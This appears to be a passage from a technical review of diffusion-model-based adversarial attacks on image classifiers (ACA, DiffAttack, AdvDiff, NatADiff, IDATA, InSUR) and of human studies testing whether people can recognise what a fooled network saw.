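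The attack resembles a pixel attack applied to the code. In each round, the attacker regenerates the image, computes the surrogate's loss and moves every number in z_T by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Jiang and colleagues use ten rounds with steps of 0.04 and keep every number within 0.4 of its original value. The pixels have no such limit, and how much they change depends on the image the diffusion model generates from the new code.

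### ACA and DiffAttack

The exact gradient for z_T has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a great deal of memory. ACA, a 2023 attack, avoids this with a shortcut:

∇L with respect to z_T ≈ ρ · (∇L with respect to z₀)

It computes the gradient for the finished code and multiplies it by a constant ρ, as if the denoising steps only rescaled the code. The approximation is crude because the steps also mix information between positions. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with the exact gradient in their own attack, the success rate on nine unseen networks rose from 75.3% to 88.0%, although the exact version also used ten denoising steps instead of 50.

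Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA as mapping a photo onto a low-dimensional manifold in the diffusion model's latent space and then moving along it. This keeps the image realistic but can change its content. The early denoising steps determine the layout, so a change to z_T can alter the whole scene. Jiang and colleagues found that adding even a little noise to z_T could produce a picture that no longer matched the original. In their tests, ACA's images had an SSIM of 0.61, the lowest of the eight attacks they compared for image quality, including three versions of their own attack.

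DiffAttack, also from 2023, uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the scene's layout. A cross-attention map records how strongly each location in the image draws on each word of the prompt. The map for "hen" is typically strongest over the hen. A self-attention map records how strongly each location draws on the other locations, which reflects the layout. As Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *IDATA*, DiffAttack disturbs the cross-attention maps while keeping the self-attention maps consistent with the original. It also raises the surrogate's loss, as other attacks do.

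The cross-attention term is meant to improve transfer. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced DiffAttack, calls it an "implicit" ensemble attack. The diffusion model has learned which image regions match which words, so breaking that link is somewhat like attacking a CLIP classifier alongside the surrogate.

Nothing in these terms favours a new object or part, so they should change the texture and leave the scene as it was. The published comparisons fit this. Pan and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance from the original of 0.13 to 0.14 for DiffAttack and 0.38 to 0.39 for ACA. The visible flaw they point out in DiffAttack's images is oversharpening, for example on a steamed bun. *SCA* (2024) likewise tries to keep the content from drifting, using a modified inversion and semantic guidance during the optimisation.

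Some editing attacks bring in content from a second photo. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, inverted two photos and combined their codes:

z = (1 − m) · z_source + m · z_other

The mask m is 1 in the regions that matter most to the classifier, according to an activation or saliency map, and 0 elsewhere. The attack starts with a small mask and enlarges it until the label changes. It needs no gradient through the diffusion model, and it succeeded about 99% of the time against a network that recognises 307 people's faces.

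A transplanted eye or mouth is easy to name, but it may change who the picture shows. As a set, the transplants also looked less like real photos. Their FID was 64 to 66, compared with about 37 when Wang and colleagues optimised the code or the model's weights with full access to the network, and 31 for the unaltered photos.

### Adding the classifier to the sampler

Steering attacks use the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image x. The score points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest, and denoising follows it. A diffusion model's noise prediction n̂ gives the score as −n̂/√(1 − aₜ).

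AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao introduced in 2024, adds the attacked classifier to the score. As restated by Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, the formula is

score = −[ω · n̂(x, y) + (1 − ω) · n̂(x)] / √(1 − aₜ) + s · ∇ log p(y′ | x)

where y is the class the image should show and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants.

- n̂(x) is the noise predicted without a prompt. Removing it moves the image towards any plausible picture.
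- n̂(x, y) is the noise predicted when the prompt names the class y. The weight ω exaggerates the effect of the prompt. If the prediction for one value is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, ω = 7.5 gives 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95.
- √(1 − aₜ) is the current noise level, and dividing by it turns a noise prediction into a score.
- ∇ log p(y′ | x) is the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the wrong label fastest, and s is its strength.

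The separate terms come from treating the two labels as independent once the image is known:

p(x, y, y′) = p(x) · p(y | x) · p(y′ | x)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Images that are probable under this distribution look plausible, show a tiger according to the diffusion model, and are labeled "toilet paper" by the classifier.

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on the noisy images that occur midway through sampling. Collins and colleagues therefore decode the estimate ẑ₀ into an image at each step and give that image to the classifier.

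### Why steering tends to add invisible noise

Researchers first used classifier guidance to generate ordinary images. If the classifier was trained on noisy images, its gradient for "dog" makes the diffusion model generate a dog. With an off-the-shelf classifier, the same formula often produces the image the model would have generated anyway, but the classifier now labels it "dog". Collins and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise with and without AdvDiff's classifier term, and the images differed by about what a norm-bounded pixel attack would add.

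Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model encourages such noise, which is surprising because its role is to keep the image natural. The denoiser pulls the image towards natural pictures and suppresses visible oddities. Meanwhile, the classifier's gradient points to the nearest images with the target label, and pixel attacks show that such images lie within a few brightness levels of almost any photo. A faint pattern can therefore give a picture of a tiger the target label while keeping it natural-looking. Adding visible toilet-paper features would require a much larger change, which the denoiser counteracts along the way.

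A classifier trained on noisy images behaves differently because the noise hides faint patterns, so only visible features can raise its score. Collins and colleagues compare this training to adversarial training. Their comparison fits the earlier finding that perturbations against robustly trained networks tend to show features of another class.

NatADiff presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and its AdvDiff example has another possible cause. In the paper's settings, AdvDiff's classifier term was active only at the lowest 200 of 1,000 noise levels, while NatADiff's own term starts at level 700. In those lowest levels the layout is settled and only fine detail remains, so a gradient applied there could hardly add a new part to a tiger, whatever classifier it came from.

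*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* adds that the best direction for the attack changes with the noise level. A pattern that works early in sampling may fail by the end, so early steps contribute less than they could.

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) is designed to stop strong classifier gradients from corrupting the image. It turns the gradient off as soon as the classifier outputs the target label, turns it back on if later denoising undoes the attack, and leaves it on after two failed attempts. It also smooths the gradient's direction with a running average of past gradients. These steps keep the result close to the image that the prompt alone would have produced, which helps realism but leaves little change that a person could name.

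### NatADiff's two remedies

NatADiff aims to make the target class's features visible. It imitates natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photos that a classifier gets wrong. Collins and colleagues believe many of these errors come from misleading context. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a school bus beside snowbanks "snowplow" and a snail with a dark shadow "cockroach".

One remedy is to average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture before computing the gradient. Faint patterns depend on the exact alignment of pixels, so their contributions tend to cancel across copies, while a visible feature survives a crop or rotation. Collins and colleagues then scale the gradient to length 1, so that s alone sets its strength.

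Averaging was not enough, in their view. It removes many of the nearby solutions, but an image that starts far from any natural example of the error may then drift into something unnatural. They therefore added what they call adversarial boundary guidance, which uses a second prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". The bracket in AdvDiff's formula becomes

n̂(x) + ω(1 − μ) · v_y + ρμ · v_both

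where v_y = n̂(x, y) − n̂(x) is the effect of the prompt "tiger", and v_both is the effect of the combined prompt. With their settings of ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, "tiger" gets a weight of 6 and the combined prompt a weight of 1.5.

NatADiff also repeats some of the sampling steps. Between noise levels 800 and 500, it adds noise back and denoises again, up to five times, so that the diffusion model can repair damage. Generating one image takes 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 for AdvDiff.

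The table shows what each part contributes when the attacker uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and picks the target at random. The averages leave out ResNet-50. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural adversarial examples, so a low FID to it should mean that the generated images resemble natural images that classifiers get wrong.

| Version | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on eight other networks | FID to ordinary photos | FID to ImageNet-A |
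|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| NatADiff without transformed copies | 98.7% | 42.4% | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| NatADiff without the combined prompt (μ = 0) | 95.2% | 46.7% | 67.7 | 78.9 |
| NatADiff (μ = 0.2) | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff (μ = 0.5) | 98.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 | 80.1 |

Transformed copies improve transfer by about nine points, and the combined prompt improves it by about five. Without transformed copies, NatADiff still transfers 11 points better than AdvDiff. That gain must come from the prompt, the repeated steps and the different guidance schedule, so invisible noise explains only part of the improvement.

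Transfer keeps rising as μ increases, but the image also becomes more likely to actually show the target. At high values, Collins and colleagues saw some images that contained both the original object and the target, and others in which the target had entirely replaced the original. They chose μ = 0.2 because they found no such images when they inspected the results at that setting.

Because the combined prompt mentions toilet paper, Stable Diffusion draws toilet-paper features whether or not the attacked classifier relies on them. Collins and colleagues call these features "classifier-agnostic" and attribute the better transfer to them. This helps an attacker, but it makes the features weaker evidence about any particular classifier. A digit generator likewise produces digit-like changes whatever it is used to attack.

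### How much of the transfer is the attack

When NatADiff selects its own target, it uses the class whose name is closest to the true class in CLIP's text space. With these targets, its average success on the other eight networks rises to 64.3%, compared with 38.9% for AdvDiff. From the same surrogate, ACA reached 49.6%, DiffAttack 41.6% and a pixel attack 7.3%. The errors can be mild, though, such as confusing two similar dog breeds.

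These rates count every misclassified image, including those the network would have got wrong without an attack. Collins and colleagues give a baseline error of about 6%, but they measured it on real photos, and generated images are much harder to classify. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of unattacked Stable Diffusion images when they used all the ImageNet class names as prompts, and 72% after they removed ambiguous names such as "drake".

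NatADiff's results also suggest that the baseline error rate is high. With the classifier term at its lowest tested strength, its images still fooled ResNet-50 38% of the time and the other networks 33% of the time. Most of AdvDiff's 31.4% transfer rate may therefore be errors that would have happened without the attack. NatADiff's lead over AdvDiff is easier to interpret than its lead over ACA and DiffAttack, because NatADiff and AdvDiff start from the same generator, while ACA and DiffAttack start from real photos.

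The FID results are also mixed. NatADiff comes closer to ImageNet-A than AdvDiff does when the targets are random. With similar targets, it is farther for two of the three surrogates (95.9 against 92.7 for ResNet-50, for example). DiffAttack scored 76.8, slightly better than NatADiff's best result, although it has no mechanism for adding features of a target class. Collins and colleagues attribute this to DiffAttack's source photos already being close to ImageNet-A, but their table gives those photos an FID of 94.7. A low FID to ImageNet-A evidently does not require the misleading features that NatADiff was built to add.

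Random targets worked badly against ViT-H, the largest network Collins and colleagues tested. The images had visible artefacts and an FID of 88.0 relative to ordinary photos, and the researchers acknowledge that the artefacts inflated the success rate.

### What 22 people saw

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 randomly chosen NatADiff images and asked whether each contained the true class, the target class or neither. Participants chose the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. The study limited the images to 148 easily recognised classes because untrained people do poorly on many of ImageNet's finer distinctions.

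This is good evidence that the attack usually preserves the class, at least for familiar objects. The study had no unattacked images for comparison, so some of the remaining 9% may be poor Stable Diffusion outputs rather than effects of the attack. Collins and colleagues compare the figure with a 10% rate from the AdvDiff paper, but that rate was for handwritten digits. An attacker could also look through the images and discard the failures.

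The question did not measure whether the perturbation was imperceptible or readable. A person who answered "tiger" may still have noticed something odd about its fur. People also did not have to guess the target class or say which feature came from it.

### A product of two distributions

AdvPP, a 2024 attack, treats an adversarial example as a sample from a probability distribution. Fazlija and colleagues give its form:

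p_adv(x) = p_vic(x | y′) · p_dis(x | x_original)

The victim distribution p_vic is an exponential function of the classifier's loss and gives higher probability to images that the classifier assigns the target label. The distance distribution p_dis gives higher probability to images with the same meaning as the original photo. It is a generative model, either trained on altered copies of the photo that keep its meaning or fine-tuned from an existing diffusion model.

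A product is large only if neither factor is close to zero. Take three candidate images with invented relative values:

| Candidate | p_vic | p_dis | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photo | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| The photo, slightly bent and recoloured | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| A real picture of the target class | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A sample is most likely to look like the bent photo. This outcome depends heavily on p_dis. If p_dis were constant within a pixel budget ε and zero outside it, the most probable images would be those of an ordinary norm-bounded attack. If p_dis is instead derived from bent and recoloured copies, it favours images changed in those ways.

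This formulation shows explicitly where the structure comes from, but it still allows invisible noise. If p_dis is nearly as high for a photo with faint noise as for the photo itself, adding noise remains the easiest way to raise p_vic.

### Keeping the photo in place

Several newer editing attacks try to limit how much the image changes. Jiang and colleagues treat similarity and attack strength as conflicting preferences and handle them one after the other. They first train a small set of extra weights so that the diffusion model reproduces the given photo, even from a disturbed code. They then optimise the code against the surrogate, adding classifier gradients in the last ten denoising steps.

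With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised SSIM from ACA's 0.61 to 0.67–0.69 and lowered LPIPS from 0.37 to 0.23–0.25. Changing the numerical form of the text prompt instead of the image code kept the photo even closer to the original, with an SSIM of 0.82, but cut success on unseen networks from 88.0% to 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues describe the visible changes as subtle and mainly in the background.

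Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation*, report the opposite, with changes mostly on the foreground subject. They add only one or two of 20 noise steps before optimising the code, which leaves the layout intact. Their targets were detectors of AI-generated images, which may explain the difference, since the main subject probably affects such a detector's output. Whether a change is in the foreground or the background, its location does not make it something a viewer could name.

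Pan and colleagues restrict the attack to coarse changes. Their method, IDATA, inverts a photo through 20 of 50 noise steps and uses a wavelet transform to split the resulting code into coarse and fine parts. The coarse part has one number for each two-by-two block of positions, and the attack may change only these numbers. Raising one of them by 1 adds 0.5 to each of the four values in its block, so the perturbation cannot vary within a block as static does.

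They also keep two linked copies of the code, so they can recompute each earlier state exactly from the later one instead of storing it. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and made it practical to optimise through more denoising steps.

In Pan and colleagues' ablation, with the linked copies in place, limiting the attack to the coarse part made the changes less visible (LPIPS fell from 0.159 to 0.138) but slightly lowered average success, from 67.3% to 65.0%. This differs from the benefit they argue for, which is that coarse changes transfer better because different networks share coarse structure. A coarse change could be a shift in lighting or colour, but IDATA also penalises LPIPS directly, which favours photos that look unchanged.

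### A preview of the finished image

InSUR, the attack in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example*, generates images from a text instruction and tries to make the early denoising steps useful to the attack. At each noise level, it takes up to four large denoising steps to produce a rough preview of the final image. The classifier scores the preview, and the attack uses the gradient of that score to adjust the current noisy image. Because the gradient reflects how an early change affects the denoised image, the attack can make larger changes before the layout is fixed.

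With ViT-B as the surrogate, four-step previews raised the average success rate from 43.3% to 60.1% and slightly lowered LPIPS. InSUR measures success more strictly than NatADiff does, because it also generates an unattacked twin of each image and requires the classifier to label the twin correctly. It also uses the twin to limit the attack, by keeping the two images within a set distance of each other during sampling.

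InSUR can also apply the text prompt more weakly near the edges of the picture. This gives the attack more freedom in the background, where the generator would otherwise draw similar scenery each time. When the allowed distance was small, removing the prompt's influence at the edges raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3%. At a larger distance, it made no difference.

In the paper's examples, the attack adds fog around a castle and alters the lighting on a jellyfish. Both changes are easy to name and fit the scene, like the repainted wall behind the lizard, but the fog gives little hint of the wrong label.

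### Which designs leave a nameable change

All these attacks rely on a denoiser for realism, but realism alone does not produce a feature that people can point to. In most cases the visible content comes from something the attacker supplied:

| Attack | What holds the picture together | What tends to change visibly |
|---|---|---|
| ACA | The diffusion model's latent manifold | Much of the scene, redrawn |
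| DiffAttack | Self-attention maps | Texture and sharpness |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weights tuned to the photo | Small details, mainly in the background |
| IDATA | A limit to coarse changes and an LPIPS penalty | Very little |
| Wang and colleagues (transplant) | The untouched part of the code | Features from a second photo |
| AdvDiff and VENOM | The prompt for the true class | Very little in successful images |
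| InSUR | An unattacked twin | Local effects such as fog or lighting |
| NatADiff | Two prompts and repeated denoising | Features of the target class |

Transplants and NatADiff's combined prompt are the most reliable ways to get a change that people can name, because they specify the content in advance. InSUR can produce such a change without specifying it, though the researchers selected its examples. ACA can change an image a great deal without leaving any single feature that stands out. The goal or result of AdvDiff, VENOM, DiffAttack and IDATA is mostly a realistic image with no obvious addition.

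NatADiff may be most useful for learning about a classifier when it uses transformed copies but no combined prompt. Any feature of the target class would then have to come from the classifier's gradient, filtered through the diffusion model, rather than from text that names the target. Collins and colleagues report that transformed copies make such features more visible, but their study with people used images made with both transformed copies and the combined prompt.

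## Can people tell what the model saw?

A fair test of readability needs viewers who don't already know the network's label for the image. Most tests use forced choice, in which the viewer sees an image and several class names and must pick one name, even if none seems right. One name is the network's label, and the others are foils. With k names, a viewer who guesses at random picks the network's label 1/k of the time, which is the chance level c.

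Scores from tests with different chance levels are hard to compare directly. A rough correction assumes that people recognise a share r of the images and guess on the rest. Their agreement with the network is then p = r + (1 − r)·c, so

r = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Agreement of 74% gives r = 48% when people choose between two names and r = 71% when they choose among ten. Researchers can also let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses on images that have lost most of their content.

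The highest agreement any network can reach with people is usually below 100%, because people disagree with one another. If eight of ten viewers call a blurry animal a lion and two call it a retriever, no single answer can match more than 80% of them.

### Ninety per cent of the people, ten per cent of the answers

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight forced-choice experiments with 1,800 people online. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers.

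Their main images were 48 patterns that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved until the network AlexNet labelled them as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. These "fooling images" have no true class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Other experiments used altered digits, photos with a small noisy patch in one corner, and rendered 3D objects with an adversarial surface texture.

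Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate the average rate of agreement. The table also gives r, the share of images that people would have to recognise to reach that average if they guessed on the rest.

| Task | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance | r |
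|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static: match one of eight images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits: nine wrong digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5% |
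| Photos with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The 90% and the 10% in the "What is this?" row describe the same answers. If ten people each label 48 patterns by guessing, each will match the network once on average. If nine of them instead match it on five patterns and one matches it on none, 90% of the participants are above chance, but only 45 of the 480 answers, or 9.4%, match the network's.

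In the "What is this?" experiment, 156 of 174 people counted as above chance, with an average of 4.8 matches with the network out of 48. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the patterns.

The counting rule was also lenient. It counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as above chance. If people guessed at random, about 26% would get at least two matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the rule would count about 45% of them as above chance.

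The r column suggests that people mostly eliminated labels rather than recognised objects. If they had recognised 48% of the patterns when given two labels, they should have named at least 48% from the longer list, but they named about 10%. Someone looking at a golden blob can reject "pinwheel" and choose "bagel" on colour alone. Eliminating labels this way helps much less when the list contains several golden or round things.

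Agreement also varied widely between patterns, which the average doesn't show. One pattern clearly looked like a chain-link fence, which was the network's label for it. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement in the long-list test was at or below chance.

### The choice of foils

If people work by elimination, their score should depend on the foils. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels each, so chance was 25%. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the foils were random, but 28.5% of the time when the foils shared a visible feature with the pattern. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Readability, measured by r, fell from 33% to 5% on the same images.

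The choice of image mattered just as much. The evolutionary search had produced five patterns for each class, and the network labelled all of them with over 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. When other people labelled the selected patterns, their agreement with the network was well above chance for the "most like" patterns and significantly below it for the "least like" ones. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), an earlier conference paper on the same dispute, also found that agreement ranged from well below to well above chance, depending on such choices.

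Dujmović and colleagues also made new images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a network was over 99% confident in a class. People saw three of these images at a time and tried to pick the one that matched a named class. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

Firestone replied in the peer reviews that the journal *eLife* published with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He was a named reviewer, and one review is evidently his because it mentions a message that Nguyen "wrote to us" about the 2019 study. In that review, he argues that the study aimed only to refute the statement that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

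The review compares this to claiming that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose weight, even if most of them lose very little. By the same logic, the observed 90% is more impressive if blindfolded people score 45% than if chance were 50%. The review adds that people answered the 48-label test within a few seconds, too fast to have read all the labels, which would explain part of the drop from 48% to 8%.

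It also objects to the competing foils as "double-dipping", because the researchers picked labels that looked right to them and then found that they looked right to other people. This is a fair objection to reading 28.5% as the true level of readability. But the network rejected the same foils with over 99% confidence, so it must have used something that people either could not see or did not consider relevant. Foils chosen by a fixed rule, such as a random draw from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, would avoid the problem.

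The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The published critique accepts that counting participants is a reasonable way to test whether agreement exceeds chance, and the review accepts the chance-level result for the gradient images. People can tell which class the network assigned to some of the patterns, but not to most of them.

### Faint perturbations and small biases

The patches and altered digits in these experiments had visible noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People rarely mislabel a single photo after such a change, so the researchers used a more sensitive test, in which people saw two altered copies of the same photo side by side, with no time limit, and chose which looked more like a given class.

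If both copies show the same omelette, the omelette gives people no reason to pick one as more cat-like, so even a weak influence from the perturbation can change their choice. Nearly 1,200 people took part in three versions of the test. The bias is how far above 50% the rate of choosing the copy that the networks favoured was, given as a 95% confidence interval across all budgets.

| The two copies | Bias (points) | Another possible cause |
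|---|---|---|
| A cat photo made more and less cat-like for the networks | 3 to 5 | One copy may be sharper |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 | The flipped perturbation may be less noticeable |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and one altered towards another class | 5 to 7 | People may interpret the odd question differently |

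The flipped perturbation is a good control because it contains exactly the same values as the original, in mirrored positions. Flipping removes its match with the photo, so any preference between the flipped and unflipped copies must come from how the perturbation fits the photo. The unflipped copies did look more distorted, but a separate test suggested that people weren't basing their choices on this.

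The version with two target classes is the most convincing. People's choices between the same two pictures shifted when the question changed from one class to the other. General damage to the photo can't produce that result, so viewers must have picked up some information about the target class.

The effect on people is small. With a budget of two levels, people picked the expected copy 52% of the time (r = 4%), while a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time (r = 71%).

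People could average 52% by clearly noticing a cat-like feature in 4% of trials and guessing in the rest, or by leaning very slightly towards the right answer every time without knowing why. The score therefore doesn't show that anyone saw a cat. In the version with two target classes, Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused the effect, but this doesn't establish what people experienced in any one trial.

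Forced choice is useful because it can detect knowledge that people can't put into words. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argued from experiments on adversarial speech that direct questions underestimate how much people and machines have in common, since people can't explicitly report much of what they perceive. A bias in forced choice is therefore evidence that a perturbation influences people, but weak evidence that they can read it. Veerabadran's viewers were also given the target class. To test conscious reading, researchers could ask people to describe what changed, or to pick the target from a long list and rate their confidence.

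A weak influence can still matter across many people. If 1,000 people judged the same pair independently, each with a 52% chance of choosing the expected copy, a majority would choose it about 90% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone could use such perturbations to bias impressions on a large scale, though they tested only object classes.

### Perturbations that people do read

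Perturbations are far easier for people to read when they come from a network trained to resist attacks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked ordinary and robustly trained versions of ResNet-50, then showed 119 people the images for a fifth of a second each. People chose from nine animal groups, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

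Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation to 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Untargeted perturbations from a robust network made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original class. Targeted ones made people choose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a photo of the target class within the same limit also had almost no effect, so the robust network's perturbations must convey the target much more efficiently than a blended photo does.

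These perturbations are larger than the ones Veerabadran and colleagues used. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photo, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. A perturbation limited to eight levels per value can have a length of at most 12. But some people recognised the target at lengths well below 30. At a length of 9, or about six levels per value, people chose the target 10% of the time.

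This is the clearest evidence that people can see what a network responded to, but these images largely fail as attacks because they change people's answers too. In one, a hen's comb grows until people call it a rooster. People were also harder to fool than the networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong for people to make errors as often as a second robust network did.

### Images that a generator drew

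A generator can make an image readable whatever the classifier relies on, so studies of generated images have to separate what people recognise from what the classifier used. Reznik did this by setting classifiers against each other. The study searched the codes of BigGAN for images that one robust classifier confidently labelled as one class and another robust classifier confidently labelled as a different one, for instance "lion" and "race car". The search minimised

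−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers and A and B are the classes assigned to them. It also adjusted how strongly BigGAN drew on each of the two classes. With four classifiers and eight classes, this produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two classes, and ten of them judged each image.

People's answers matched each classifier's on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it. To find out how high agreement could be, Reznik predicted each person's answer from the majority vote of the other nine people who saw the same image. These predictions were right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer, and when people marked their answers as "certain".

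The 50% is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of those answers, so every human answer matched exactly one classifier. The four scores therefore had to average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers were. A single classifier could still have scored much higher if the others scored lower. When Reznik simulated human answers from one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the actual results, none of the four stood out as closer to people.

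The images made to target other classifiers are a better test of how closely the classifiers match people. On those images, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, while two of the seventeen classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, no more often than a classifier agreed with a person.

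People may have agreed without recognising the objects. They had no "neither" button, and BigGAN used both classes to generate the images, so some images may just have looked more like a lion than a race car. Still, people interpreted the images consistently, and their interpretations were weak predictors of a targeted classifier's output.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a similar method to make images that classifiers disagree on, but wanted people to disagree on them too. They guided a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits so that one classifier labeled the image as, say, a 3 and another labeled it as a 7. For some images, they instead guided the model so that a single classifier was evenly split between two digits. After excluding careless participants, they had answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. People could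 pick any digit from 0 to 9.

For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Without the diffusion model, the same kind of optimisation produced images that people could hardly recognise, and their answers were nearly random.

Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if each of the two digits got at least 10% of the answers. But each image got only about six answers, so one answer for the other digit, even one given by accident, was enough. The images had also passed a filter trained on people's judgements of whether a picture showed a digit at all, so part of their readability came from that selection.

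People's choices also depended on the classifier. They chose the digit that the classifier was steering towards in nearly 60% of cases for the two best networks, but in only about 20% for a simple linear classifier. The same diffusion model generated all the images, so it can't account for that difference. It produces strokes that people can read, and the classifier's gradient influences which digit they form.

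Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate network for each of 18 people, using that person's answers. They then made images intended to look like one digit to one person and a different digit to another. The two people split between the intended digits only 3 percentage points more often than they had on the first-round images. When they did split, each person saw the digit intended for them 12 percentage points more often than before. People differ in how they read ambiguous digits, and a network can learn some of those differences from a few hundred answers.

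### From shared readings to shared features

Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks give priority to at least some of the same image features. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People can tell from an image which class the network saw.
2. They can tell because they use the same features as the network.
3. The network uses those features on ordinary images too, and not just on images made to fool it.

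How well people can tell what the model saw depends mostly on the attack. They do it well for perturbations from robust networks, poorly for most evolved patterns, and not at all for the gradient images that Dujmović and colleagues made from noise. The labelling test by Menn and colleagues doesn't measure this, because people in it named the original object, not the network's wrong label.

Zhou and Firestone attributed some failures to eyesight. Many faint perturbations are too small for people to see, and some are too small for a monitor to display, so failure to read them is weak evidence of how people recognise objects. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* makes the general point that a difference in behaviour may come from such superficial limits. But eyesight can't explain why people read some evolved patterns and not others from the same algorithm. Dujmović and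 colleagues also point to attacks that shift an image's colours, such as SemAdv, where people see the change but don't treat it as relevant to the object's class.

Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people can generally interpret a perturbation if it is visible, transfers between networks and fools a system that has human-level accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues tested a version of this with 20 evolved patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People scored well above chance with random foils and slightly below chance with competing foils. Networks agreed with each other on over 90% of these patterns, but with people on only about 10%. A pattern can therefore transfer well between networks even when people can't tell what the networks see in it.

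People who guess the label may still be using different features from the network. Someone who picks "volcano" because of the orange curve might be using the same cue as the network, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that both are choosing the best available label. They compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction a classifier can't express. But the orange curve fits a table lamp about as well, so colour alone can't explain the network's 99% confidence. Recolouring the curve and checking whether the label changes would test how much the network relies on its colour. Casper and colleagues did a similar test of their reading of the coloured circles by pasting in a traffic light.

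Veerabadran and colleagues found some evidence about which features people and networks share by showing people two copies of a photo, both perturbed toward the same target class. One perturbation came from a convolutional network, and the other from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image and relies somewhat more on shape. People chose the self-attention version as more like the target in 60% to 63% of trials. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the copy with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength explains very little of the preference.

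Gaziv's results are stronger evidence for shared features, because the perturbations made people see the specific class the network had been steered towards. A coincidental resemblance would be unlikely to work for targets across nine animal groups. However, this applies to networks trained to resist attacks. Perturbations made with the ordinary network in the same experiment had no such effect on people.

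The claim that robust networks recognise objects the way people do needs further evidence. Gaziv and colleagues altered an image towards a class until people saw that class too, whereas Reznik looked for images on which robust classifiers disagree. Networks and people can share many features and still place the boundary between two classes differently. Robust training only teaches a network to keep its label stable close to ordinary photos, so it doesn't directly constrain how the network labels images farther away.

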